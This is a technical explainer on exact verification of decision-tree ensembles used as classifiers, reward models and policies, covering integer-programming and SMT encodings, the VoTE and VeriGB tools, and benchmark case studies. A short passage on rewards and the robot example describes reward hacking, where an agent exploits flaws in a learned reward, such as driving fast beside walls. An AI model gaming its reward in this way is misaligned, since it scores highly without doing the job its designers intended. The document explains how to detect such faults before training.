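# Exact verification of tree-structured reward and policy models

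## Tree models, rewards, policies and exact proof

A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests, such as "is the distance below 2?", to a leaf that holds the output. Sums of many such trees are among the most widely used models for data in rows and columns, such as loan records or sensor readings. Each test compares one number with a fixed threshold, so a tree model has only finitely many outputs, each constant over a region with straight edges. A program can therefore prove that the model meets a requirement for every possible input, or find an input for which it fails. Researchers developed this kind of exact verification mainly for classifiers, but it applies equally to reward models, which score an agent's behaviour, and policies, which choose the agent's next action.

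### Trees, boxes and sums

An input reaches a given leaf only if it passes every test on the way there. Each test puts a lower or an upper limit on one feature, which is one of the numbers that describe the input. Together the limits define a box, which is a rectangle for two features, a block for three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The boxes of one tree cover the input space without overlapping. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines a decision tree simply as a partition of the input space with one output for each part. Trees whose tests combine several features have regions with slanted boundaries instead of boxes, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom use them.

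A single small tree is easy to read and often not very accurate, so practitioners combine many. A random forest averages the outputs of trees that a training program grows on different random samples of the data. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each new tree correcting errors that the earlier ones still make. Apart from the division that turns a sum into an average, both have the form

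$$f(x) = \beta_0 + T_1(x) + T_2(x) + \dots + T_M(x),$$

where $T_m(x)$ is the value of the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $m$ and $\beta_0$ is a constant. A classifier with two classes then compares $f(x)$ with a cut-off, usually zero. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes these ensembles as the preferred choice for tabular data among practitioners and in data-science competitions, and cites studies in which they outperform deep neural networks on such data.

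### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that chooses its action in each state. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard goal of training, which is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

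$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The environment fixes the states and the consequences of actions, but someone has to supply $R$. Designers can write it by hand or fit a reward model to human demonstrations, descriptions of a goal, or comparisons in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the usual assumption for comparisons, which is that people prefer option 1 to option 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the model's scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded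 choices, and the policy then learns to maximise the scores.

In that second stage, an agent can exploit any mistake in the reward. It may find a way to score highly without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. Yu and colleagues name this as the danger of a badly crafted reward function.

Most learned reward models are neural networks, but a reward model can also be a tree. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from human preferences. Each leaf covers a box of states and actions and assigns it one reward. A policy can take the same form, with actions in the leaves.

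### A reward with two features

For example, a wheeled robot's reward might depend on its distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle and its speed $v$, and be the sum of the outputs of two trees. Tree 1 tests only distance. Leaf a1 gives −3 if $d$ is below 2, and leaf a2 gives +1 otherwise. Tree 2 tests speed first. Leaf b1 gives +1 if $v$ is below 5. Otherwise, the tree tests distance, and leaf b2 gives +2 if $d$ is below 2, while leaf b3 gives −1 if it is not.

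| Cell | Distance $d$ | Speed $v$ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, slow | below 2 | below 5 | a1: −3 | b1: +1 | −2 |
| near, fast | below 2 | 5 or more | a1: −3 | b2: +2 | −1 |
| far, slow | 2 or more | below 5 | a2: +1 | b1: +1 | 2 |
| far, fast | 2 or more | 5 or more | a2: +1 | b3: −1 | 0 |

The highest score any state can get is 2. The scores of the best leaves in each tree, a2 and b2, add up to 3, but no state reaches both because a2 requires a distance of at least 2 and b2 requires a distance below 2. Two leaves can be active together only where their boxes overlap. Four of the six pairs of a tree 1 leaf and a tree 2 leaf overlap, and the table has a row for each of them.

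The table also shows how the score responds to each feature. More distance raises it from −2 to 2 at low speed and from −1 to 0 at high speed, so the score never falls with distance. Far from obstacles, going faster lowers the score from 2 to 0, as a designer would want. Near an obstacle, however, going faster raises the score from −2 to −1, a fault worth finding before training starts. In a corridor too narrow to get away from the walls, a robot maximising this reward drives fast. Under the preference formula, the model predicts that people would choose the fast robot beside the wall over the slow one with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%.

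### Finitely many cells, and far too many to list

What made the table possible is that the thresholds of both trees together cut the plane into four cells, with one constant score in each. The same happens in any ensemble. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, collect all the distinct thresholds that the trees apply to feature $j$ into a set $H_j$. Those thresholds divide the feature's range into $|H_j| + 1$ intervals, and a cell is a choice of one interval for each of the $p$ features. The number of cells is therefore

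$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} \left(|H_j| + 1\right).$$

The robot's reward has one distance threshold, shared by both trees, and one speed threshold, which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ cells. Two thresholds on each of two features give $3 \times 3 = 9$ cells, as in a worked example in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026). All inputs in a cell have the same outcome on every test, so one input can represent the whole cell. A question about infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to a question about a finite list.

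In principle, then, a program could prove any true statement about the model's scores by checking every cell. But the number of cells multiplies with each feature, by one more than that feature's number of thresholds, so it quickly becomes too large. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees on ten standard datasets and counted between 18 and 4,597 thresholds per model. A mid-sized model with 20 features and 50 thresholds on each has $51^{20}$ cells, or about $10^{34}$. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need over $10^{17}$ years.

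Many neighbouring cells share the same output, however, so they can be merged. To measure how much merging is possible, Vidal and colleagues took random forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, and computed the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. For a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, each forest had about 61 leaves in total, and therefore about 51 tests. If those tests used 51 different thresholds, spread evenly over the features, they would create some 25 million cells. The single tree needed only about 890 leaves on average, though this was still more than ten times as many as in the original forest, which was very small. Computing the tree took about 23 minutes.

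Probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sum of trees exceeds zero anywhere is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method is fast on every instance. This result concerns the worst case, and trained ensembles can be much easier to verify. A good method takes advantage of this by ruling out huge blocks of cells at once and looking closely only at the few that could violate the requirement.

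### Properties, counterexamples and bounds

A property is a precise statement about a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. A local property concerns inputs near one chosen input. The standard one is local robustness, which holds if the decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of the chosen one. Suppose the robot's operator accepts a state when its score is above 0. The state $d = 3$, $v = 4$ scores 2 and is accepted, as is every state that differs from it by at most 0.5 in each feature. If changes of up to 1 are allowed, robustness fails, because raising $v$ to 5 lowers the score to 0, which is not accepted.

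Global properties must hold for all inputs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define them as statements that begin "for all $x$" or "for all $x$ and $x'$". The important example with two inputs is monotonicity: the score never falls when one feature rises and the others stay fixed. In symbols, for feature $j$,

$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \ \text{for all } i \ne j \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

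A variant requires that the score never rise. Sensitivity also concerns pairs of inputs. A model is sensitive to a named set of features if changing those features alone can change its decision, for example if changing only an applicant's age can turn an approval into a refusal. Naik and colleagues point out that such questions are harder than local robustness because they require searching the entire input space rather than one neighbourhood.

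When a property fails, a single input or a pair of inputs serves as a counterexample. Suppose the robot's score is required never to rise with speed when $d$ is below 2. The states $(d = 1, v = 4)$ and $(d = 1, v = 6)$ are a counterexample because the score rises from −2 to −1. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on both states.

An exact check is a procedure that, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Cheaper methods compute a sound bound, a limit that certainly holds but may be looser than the true one. The simplest is the sum of best leaves,

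$$\max_x f(x) \;\le\; \beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_i \nu_i^m,$$

in which $\nu_i^m$ is the value of leaf $i$ in tree $m$. It needs one pass over the leaves and ignores whether their boxes overlap. For the robot it gives 3. That is enough to prove that no state scores above 3.5. It cannot settle whether any state scores above 2.5, although none does, and a tool that treated the failed proof as a fault would raise what Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a false alarm. An exact check proves the limit of 2.5, and for a limit of 1.5 it returns a state in the far, slow cell.

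Concrete inputs give lower bounds on the maximum. If some state scores 2, the maximum is at least 2, and once the upper bound has also fallen to 2, the maximum is exactly 2. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) bases its search on these two bounds, so a run that stops early still gives an interval guaranteed to contain the true maximum.

### What tests on samples cannot show

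People usually check a model by trying it on examples. The classic objection, from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), is that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example, which Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* quotes, was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all $2^{54}$ cases, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. With few enough cases, trying every one is a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This is feasible for the robot's four cells, but a large ensemble, like the multiplier, has too many cases to try.

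Samples can support a statistical conclusion. If 3,000 randomly drawn inputs reveal no fault, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way would reveal one. For a reward model, this bound may not hold for the states an agent reaches in training, because the agent moves towards whatever states score highly, and these may be rare or absent in the test data. Careful human drivers slow down near walls, so their logs would contain almost no states from the near, fast cell, and a test on those logs would miss the fault in the robot's reward.

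Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, found faults of this kind in a model that predicts lateral spreading, the sideways slide of ground towards a river bank or other open edge during an earthquake. The model had 100 boosted trees, was trained on data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, and classified 82.5% of its test sites correctly. An exact check tested it against four rules from soil engineering and found a counterexample to each within a second. Under one rule, the model should not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge when the shaking is weaker than 0.35 g. Only four training sites lie in that region and none of them spread, yet the model gives a 54% chance of spreading at 2.501 km and 0.33 g. For some other inputs, the predicted risk falls as the shaking gets stronger.

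Uniform random sampling over the four features might well have caught the first of these faults, since the region fills about a fiftieth of the input space. The odds fall sharply as the number of features grows. A box that spans a tenth of the range of each of ten features fills one ten-billionth of the space.

Results from Vidal and colleagues give a rough measure of how much of a model the test data never reach. They took their single trees, this time the ones with the fewest levels, and cut every split that had no training example on one side. On average over six datasets, this removed most of the boxes, shrinking the trees from 567 leaves to 33, but accuracy on fresh data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%.

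A proof also covers those empty boxes, but only for the inputs specified in the property being proved. Kumar's guarantees hold within stated ranges of the four features, and all but two of the sites fall within those ranges.

### The steps from 2015 to 2026

Kantchelian and colleagues began with classifiers in 2015, computing the smallest change to an input that flips the decision. They used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear goal under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Other work, including Kumar's, uses an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that checking a single tree takes time proportional to its size, and turned the problem for ensembles into a search through overlapping leaves. Devos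 and colleagues published their guided search in 2020. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains ensembles in a restricted form that makes them quick to check.

Work on global properties overlapped with this. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) used verification to guide the search for monotonicity violations in 90 models. In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained security classifiers that provably satisfy several global properties at once. By 2026, Naik and colleagues were counting the regions of the input space where a chosen feature can shift the output by more than a set margin.

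Bewley and Lecue introduced tree-structured rewards in 2021. Proofs about tree policies date from 2018 and involve a further difficulty, because an agent's safety depends on a whole sequence of actions. Such a proof has to cover the reachable set, which contains every state the agent can be in after a given number of steps from any allowed start. This set is often too intricate to compute exactly, so many methods use abstraction, which replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. If the larger set has no unsafe states, the reachable set has none either.

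## Robustness as an integer program or a logical formula (2016–2019)

Exact checks for tree ensembles grew out of research on attacks. A spammer looks for the smallest edit that gets a message past a filter, so the size of that edit measures how well the filter holds up. Kantchelian and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2016, stated the search as an optimisation problem. For a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and a distance $D$, find

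$$\min_{x'} \ D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \ne c(x).$$

This minimum distance settles local robustness around $x$ at every radius, because no closer input changes the decision and the minimising $x'$ is a counterexample for every larger radius. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient of the score, but this doesn't work for a sum of trees, whose score is constant inside each cell and jumps at the edges. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore translated the trees into a mixed-integer linear program and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

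### Trees as linear constraints

The program has one yes-or-no variable for each threshold. For the robot's reward, let $p_d$ be 1 if the distance $d$ is below 2, and let $p_v$ be 1 if the speed $v$ is below 5. Each is 0 otherwise. Both trees test the distance against 2, so they share $p_d$. The two variables together identify the cell.

A feature with several thresholds needs constraints that keep its variables consistent, because a distance below 2 is also below 4. If the thresholds are $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ and $p_i$ stands for "the feature is below $\tau_i$", the constraints are

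$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K.$$

They allow exactly $K+1$ patterns of zeros and ones, one for each interval between thresholds.

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 if it does not. In every tree the leaf variables add up to 1. At the top of a tree, the test's threshold variable $p$ equals the sum of the leaf variables on its "yes" side. The input may never reach a test further down, so two inequalities replace the equality there. The "yes" leaf variables add up to at most $p$, and the "no" leaf variables to at most $1-p$. If $p$ is 1, every "no" leaf variable below that test must be 0, and if $p$ is 0, every "yes" leaf variable must be 0.

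With the leaf names standing for their variables, the program for the robot's highest score is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & -3a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + 2b_2 - b_3 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 1, \\
& a_1 = p_d, \qquad b_1 = p_v, \\
& b_2 \le p_d \le 1 - b_3, \\
& p_d,\, p_v \in \{0,1\}, \qquad 0 \le a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2, b_3 \le 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $p_d = 0$ and $p_v = 1$, the far, slow cell, with a score of 2. The constraints exclude $a_2 = b_2 = 1$ because $b_2 = 1$ forces $p_d = 1$, which forces $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$.

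Only the threshold variables have to be whole numbers. The last line lets the leaf variables take any value from 0 to 1, but the threshold variables determine them. Once the threshold variables are set to 0 or 1, each test on the way down a tree forces the variables for all the leaves on one side of it to 0. Only one leaf is left after the last test, and its variable must be 1 because the tree's leaf variables add up to 1.

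Leaving the leaf variables continuous saves time because the solver has fewer candidates to branch on. These solvers use a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets every variable take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly and whose optimum is an upper bound on the true one. If any variable that must be a whole number comes out fractional, the solver picks one such variable, tries 0 and 1 separately, and drops any branch whose bound is no better than the best valid solution found so far.

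In the robot example, the solver never has to branch. Substituting the equalities into the objective gives $-4p_d + 2p_v + 3b_2$. Since $b_2 \le p_d$, this is at most $2p_v - p_d$, and so at most 2 even when the variables can be fractional. This bound is tighter than the 3 obtained by summing the best leaves. In larger ensembles, the relaxed optimum can be well above the value any real input achieves, and the solver then has to branch. Kantchelian and colleagues kept the relaxation tight by avoiding the common "big-M" device, a large constant that switches a constraint off when a binary variable is 0.

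*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) addressed the problem of maximising an ensemble's score, which Kantchelian and colleagues had not attempted. It considered cases where someone controls the features, such as the prices in a supermarket or the make-up of a drug molecule. Solvers such as Gurobi handled small and medium-sized models within minutes. Methods tailored to the problem found optimal or near-optimal solutions for ensembles over thousands of molecular features within two hours. Keeping only the tests down to a chosen depth gives a smaller program, whose optimum is an upper bound on the maximum score. The bound tightens as the depth grows, starting at depth zero with the sum of each tree's best leaf.

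Mišić assumes that the model is accurate at the input the solver picks, but a learned reward may be wrong there. An agent that exploits mistakes in the reward would seek the highest-scoring state, so a designer can compute that state before training the agent and judge whether it deserves its score. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) surveys later work that added general linear constraints between features and branching rules made for trees.

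### From the highest score to the nearest counterexample

To find the nearest counterexample, the score moves from the objective into a constraint, and the distance takes its place. Take the accepted state $d = 3$, $v = 4$, which scores 2. A counterexample must score 0 or less:

$$-3a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + 2b_2 - b_3 \le 0.$$

Moving into another interval of a feature has a fixed price, because the cheapest value there is always the one closest to the original. To get below the distance threshold, $d$ must fall from 3 to just under 2. Kantchelian and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 for "just under", which makes the price 1.0001. To reach the speed threshold, $v$ must rise from 4 to 5, which costs 1. The total change is therefore

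$$1.0001\,p_d + (1 - p_v),$$

and its minimum under the constraint is 1, at the state $(3, 5)$.

The same construction works for any number of thresholds, since the penalty for moving a feature into a given interval can be written as a weighted sum of that feature's threshold variables. The weights determine which distance is measured. Weights based on squared changes give the ordinary straight-line distance, and weights that give every change a penalty of 1 count how many features change. To measure the largest change in any single feature, the solver minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as each feature's penalty.

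Linear constraints can also rule out impossible inputs. Data often represent a category, such as a vehicle type, by several on/off features, exactly one of which is on. One equation enforces this, and without it a solver might return a vehicle that is both a car and a lorry.

### Why no encoding is fast on every model

The translation takes little computation, since the number of variables and constraints is proportional to the size of the ensemble, but solving the resulting problem can take much more. Kantchelian and colleagues derived their NP-completeness result from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes all of them true.

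The proof turns each clause into a tree. Every logical variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5. The tree for a clause tests its three variables, and only one path through it corresponds to the clause being false. With $m$ clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has value $-m$, and every other leaf has value 1. The $m$ trees add up to $m$ if an assignment makes all the clauses true, and to at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$ if any clause is false. The ensemble's output is therefore above zero for some input exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, so a method that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for any ensemble could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

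The trees in this construction are only three tests deep, so the problem is hard even for shallow trees. It is also hard even when the radius is small. Every feature has its threshold at 0.5, so any neighbourhood of the point with all features at 0.5, however small, contains every assignment. Kantchelian and colleagues ran experiments to see how hard the problem is in practice for trained ensembles.

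### Twos and sixes

They trained models to tell a 2 from a 6 in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. One model was a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4, which misclassified 0.25% of the test images. Another was a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 tests deep, with an error of 0.20%. For comparison, they trained two linear classifiers, a small neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (a classifier that compares an input with stored examples), and a model built from 60 linear pieces. They then took 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each image that made each model misclassify it, under four measures of distance.

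The depth-4 ensemble can have up to 15,000 tests, yet Gurobi found the true minimum. Both tree models came out as the most fragile under every measure. Negligible changes in brightness were enough to change a classification from 6 to 2. The comparison with the linear classifiers and the 60-piece model is reliable because the solver found exact minima for those too. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had only searches that don't guarantee finding the minimum. These may have missed smaller changes, so both models could be more fragile than they looked.

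In a second experiment, they tried to make the boosted model more robust. Before adding each new tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in every training image to mislead the current ensemble, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. A fast approximate search, which repeatedly changes the single most damaging pixel, made it practical to generate the more than 11 million altered images used in training. The final model had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and an error of 0.20%.

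An attacker now had to change more pixels than for any other model in the comparison. But the repaired model was more fragile than the original under the other three measures, which depend on how much the pixels change. It was also far harder to check. Gurobi had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so the figures for this model are the best attacks found in an hour, not proven minima. The two boosted models had the same number of trees and nearly the same accuracy, so it is hard to predict from tree count and accuracy whether an exact check will finish.

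### The same trees as a logical formula

An engineer often knows the relevant distance in advance, for instance from the error of a sensor, and then only needs to check whether any input within that distance changes the decision, not find the nearest input that does. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that this replaces an optimisation problem with a feasibility problem, which is potentially much easier. SMT solvers answer questions of this kind by combining a search over the "and", "or" and "not" of a formula with a procedure for its arithmetic.

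Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, built a tool called VeriGB on the SMT solver Z3. A leaf becomes the statement that all the tests on its path hold and that the tree's output has the leaf's value. "Or" joins the leaves of a tree, and "and" joins the trees. For the robot, with $t_1$ and $t_2$ as the outputs of the two trees, this gives

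$$
\begin{aligned}
&(d < 2 \wedge t_1 = -3) \ \vee\ (d \ge 2 \wedge t_1 = 1), \\
&(v < 5 \wedge t_2 = 1) \ \vee\ (v \ge 5 \wedge d < 2 \wedge t_2 = 2) \ \vee\ (v \ge 5 \wedge d \ge 2 \wedge t_2 = -1), \\
&f = t_1 + t_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The user then adds the negation of the desired property. To check that the robot accepts every state within 1 of $(3, 4)$, the user adds the conditions $|d - 3| \le 1$, $|v - 4| \le 1$ and $f \le 0$. Z3 finds values that satisfy all the conditions, such as $d = 3$ and $v = 5$, which give a counterexample. With 0.5 in place of 1, no values work, and Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the robot accepts every state in the smaller region.

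Urban and Miné point out that no tool can automatically and precisely decide correctness for every program. Tree ensembles avoid this obstacle because the formulas that encode them contain only sums and comparisons with constants. The decision procedure for such formulas always terminates, as Kumar notes, though not necessarily quickly.

Einziger and colleagues added two shortcuts. Before calling the solver, VeriGB deletes every leaf that no input within the allowed radius can reach. Around $(3, 4)$ with a radius of 0.5, only a2 and b1 remain, so the robot's score is 2 and no search is needed. The second shortcut is for classifiers with many classes, which keep a separate sum of trees for each class and choose the class with the largest sum. VeriGB runs a smaller query for each other class, in parallel, to check whether its sum can exceed that of the original class.

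The first test used data on about 22,000 house sales, with 19 features. The models had 50 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 10. A prediction counted as robust if it moved by no more than $100,000 when six floor and land areas each changed by up to 160 square feet. Einziger and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes for each of 200 houses. It never timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but it timed out in 16% of cases on models with 500. Models with more or deeper trees were less robust, although all the models predicted about equally well.

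The digit classifiers were harder to verify. The table shows the results for 200 MNIST images when each pixel may change by one grey level out of 256.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
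| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The solver reached no verdict on 60% of the largest model's images, so the low share of proofs in the last row does not show that this model is the most fragile. It is fairer to compare models of similar accuracy on which the solver nearly always finished. Among these, it proved 53% of the images robust for the model with 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for the one with 18 trees of depth 20. On this evidence, many shallow trees are more robust and easier to check than a few deep ones.

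Einziger and colleagues also checked classifiers for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. These images have about four times as many inputs as the MNIST digits (three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels), but only about 1% of the checks timed out, even on large models. Between 78% and 88% of the images were robust. In one failure, a model mistook an 80 km/h sign for a 30 km/h sign after changes of at most 3 to each colour value. The model's confidence was a poor guide to such failures. One MNIST digit went from being classified as "1" with 95% confidence to "7" with 90%.

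### From one counterexample to all of them

A counterexample proves that a model is faulty but doesn't show how far the fault extends. Asking the solver for another tends to produce a near copy, and with continuous features there are infinitely many such copies. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues at the Japanese company Hitachi wanted to find all the violating inputs, so that a filter in front of the model could divert them to separate software (*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model…*, 2019).

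They encoded the trees for Z3 much as VeriGB does, but let the user state any property of the input and output. When the solver returns a counterexample, their program grows a box around it. The program extends the box by a small step in one direction and uses the solver to check whether the new strip contains a violation. If it does, the program keeps the strip. It then tries the next direction. Once no direction yields a violation, the program searches outside the box for another counterexample and grows a new box around that one. It stops when the solver proves that no input outside the boxes violates the property.

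Suppose the robot's score must be at most −1.5 whenever $d$ is below 2, with both features running from 0 to 10. A search might begin at $(1, 6)$, which violates this requirement because it scores −1. The search expands a box around that point until it covers the near, fast cell, with distances from 0 to 2 and speeds from 5 to 10. The solver then confirms that no violations remain outside the box. A designer could overrule the learned reward inside it. In a larger ensemble, the violations seldom fill a rectangle, so the boxes also include inputs that meet the requirement. Sato and colleagues therefore cut the boxes into pieces and discarded those where the solver found no violation.

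Their test model predicted house prices from seven features with 100 trees of depth 3. They required every predicted price to be below $10 million, every predicted price to be above $50,000, and the predicted price of every house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space to be at least $500,000. Z3 proved the upper limit in one call, which took about a second. The other two properties failed. Mapping the violations of the large-house rule took 822 calls and nearly 18 minutes, and cutting up the resulting box reduced its volume by only about a quarter.

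Mapping violations therefore takes far more computation than checking whether a property holds, and both soon become impractical as models grow. Within 24 hours, Sato and colleagues could prove the upper price limit for models of up to 320 trees, but could map violations of the large-house rule for at most 250 trees and of the lower price limit for at most 180. Coarser steps raised the maximum for the lower price limit to 220 trees, but produced boxes that block more good inputs. Each extra level of depth multiplied the running time for the two violated properties by 10 to 100. Sato and colleagues judged the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees and depths below 5.

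SMT solvers are still used for rules that mix several conditions, such as the rule on distance and shaking for Kumar's earthquake model. Kumar repeatedly trains the model, checks it with the solver, studies the counterexamples and constrains the next round of training. None of the 33 versions of the model was both more than 80% accurate and proven to satisfy all four rules.

### Enumerating the boxes

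John Törnblom, of the aircraft maker Saab and Linköping University, and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, also of Linköping, describe VoTE in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019). The tool works through the combinations of leaves directly, without a general solver. It starts with the whole input space as one box and a running total of zero. The first tree splits the box into one piece per leaf and adds the leaf's value to that piece's total. Each piece then passes through the second tree, and so on. VoTE abandons a piece as soon as the limits on a feature contradict each other.

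For the robot, tree 1 produces two pieces, one with $d < 2$ and a total of −3, and one with $d \ge 2$ and a total of 1. Tree 2 splits each piece three ways. Two of the six resulting pieces are empty, and the other four are the rows of the robot's table. VoTE passes each box and its output to a property checker, a small separate program that accepts or rejects the pair.

If the trees shared no features, $B$ trees of depth $k$ could produce up to $2^{kB}$ combinations of leaves. The number VoTE must explore depends on how early it finds contradictions between the trees' tests. Each test splits the current input region in two, and VoTE follows the smaller part first because contradictions appear sooner there. On digit-recognition models, this was 5 to 12 times faster than always going left first.

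One case study was a detector for collisions between two moving vehicles, with six input features. For each of 3,000 test cases, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked whether the detector's answer stayed the same when all the features shifted by up to 5%. Checking a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 10 took 69 seconds. The model classified 95.7% of the cases correctly and was robust on 34%. Checking a random forest with 25 trees of depth 20 took 42 minutes. Adding 750,000 noisy examples to the training data raised the share of cases on which the forest was robust from 29.6% to 32.7%, but the trees grew more branches and the check took almost 15 hours.

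In the other case study, on the digits, VoTE could list all the boxes for four trees of depth 10, but with five trees Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run after 72 hours. Contradictions arise only when two trees test the same feature, which seldom happens with 784 pixels to choose from. To get results on larger models, they allowed changes only inside a window of 5 by 5 pixels, which they moved across the image. VoTE could then handle 100 boosted trees of depth 10 in about eight minutes.

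VoTE could not always prove even the trivial property that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. For random forests, it proved this within a fraction of a second by summing the best and worst leaves. For boosted models this bound was too loose, so VoTE had to enumerate, which took over two hours on the largest collision model and was infeasible on the digits. The last step of these models is a softmax, which guarantees the property because it always gives values between 0 and 1.

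### Splitting only where the bound is too loose

Later in 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani improved on VoTE in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* by combining two techniques it already contained. The tool now bounds the output over a whole box before splitting it, and the property checker returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". The tool splits the box along the next tree only if the checker returns "unsure".

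To prove that no robot state scores above 2.5, VoTE would start with the whole space, where the bound of 3 is too high to settle the question. It then splits the space along tree 1. For $d < 2$, the total so far is −3 and tree 2 can add at most 2, so the score is at most −1 and this half passes without another split. For $d \ge 2$, the bound is still $1 + 2 = 3$, so VoTE splits that half along tree 2 and finds scores of 2 and 0, both within the limit. Passing a region early saves little work on a model this small, but in a large ensemble it lets VoTE skip every combination of the remaining trees' leaves in that region.

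For a random forest of 25 trees of depth 15 in the collision study, the time fell from 27 minutes to 2 seconds. For a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 on the digits, with the 5 by 5 window, it fell from almost six hours to 91 seconds. The speedup for boosted digit models was smaller, between 1.4 and 4.9 times.

VoTE could now also check changes to the whole image. Checking only changes inside a window had made the models look much more robust than they were. A boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 was robust on 71% of images when changes stayed inside a window, but on only 16% when any pixel could change by one grey level. The second check took six and a half hours. With 75 trees of depth 10, neither kind of ensemble gave a result. The running time was also unevenly spread across images, and in one of the longest runs a single image took 34% of the time.

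The same authors' 2021 paper, *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, measured memory use. VoTE follows one combination of leaves at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees. On the slowest model in the comparison, the rival tool Silva used 51 gigabytes and VoTE used 68 megabytes. Low memory use also made it easy to run many checks in parallel, and VoTE finished checking that model 26.5 times faster on 32 processor cores than on one.

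Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also tested models that choose actions. They used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that scores five possible instructions, such as "turn weak left", and issues the one with the lowest score. Earlier researchers had compressed its huge score table into 45 neural networks, each covering part of the input space. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled two million inputs per network, replaced all samples that broke any of ten known safety requirements, and trained boosted models with 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the data. The models agreed with more than 95% of the held-out answers, but VoTE found violations of four of the ten requirements, usually within about a second per model. The training data contained no violations, so these occurred at inputs between the samples.

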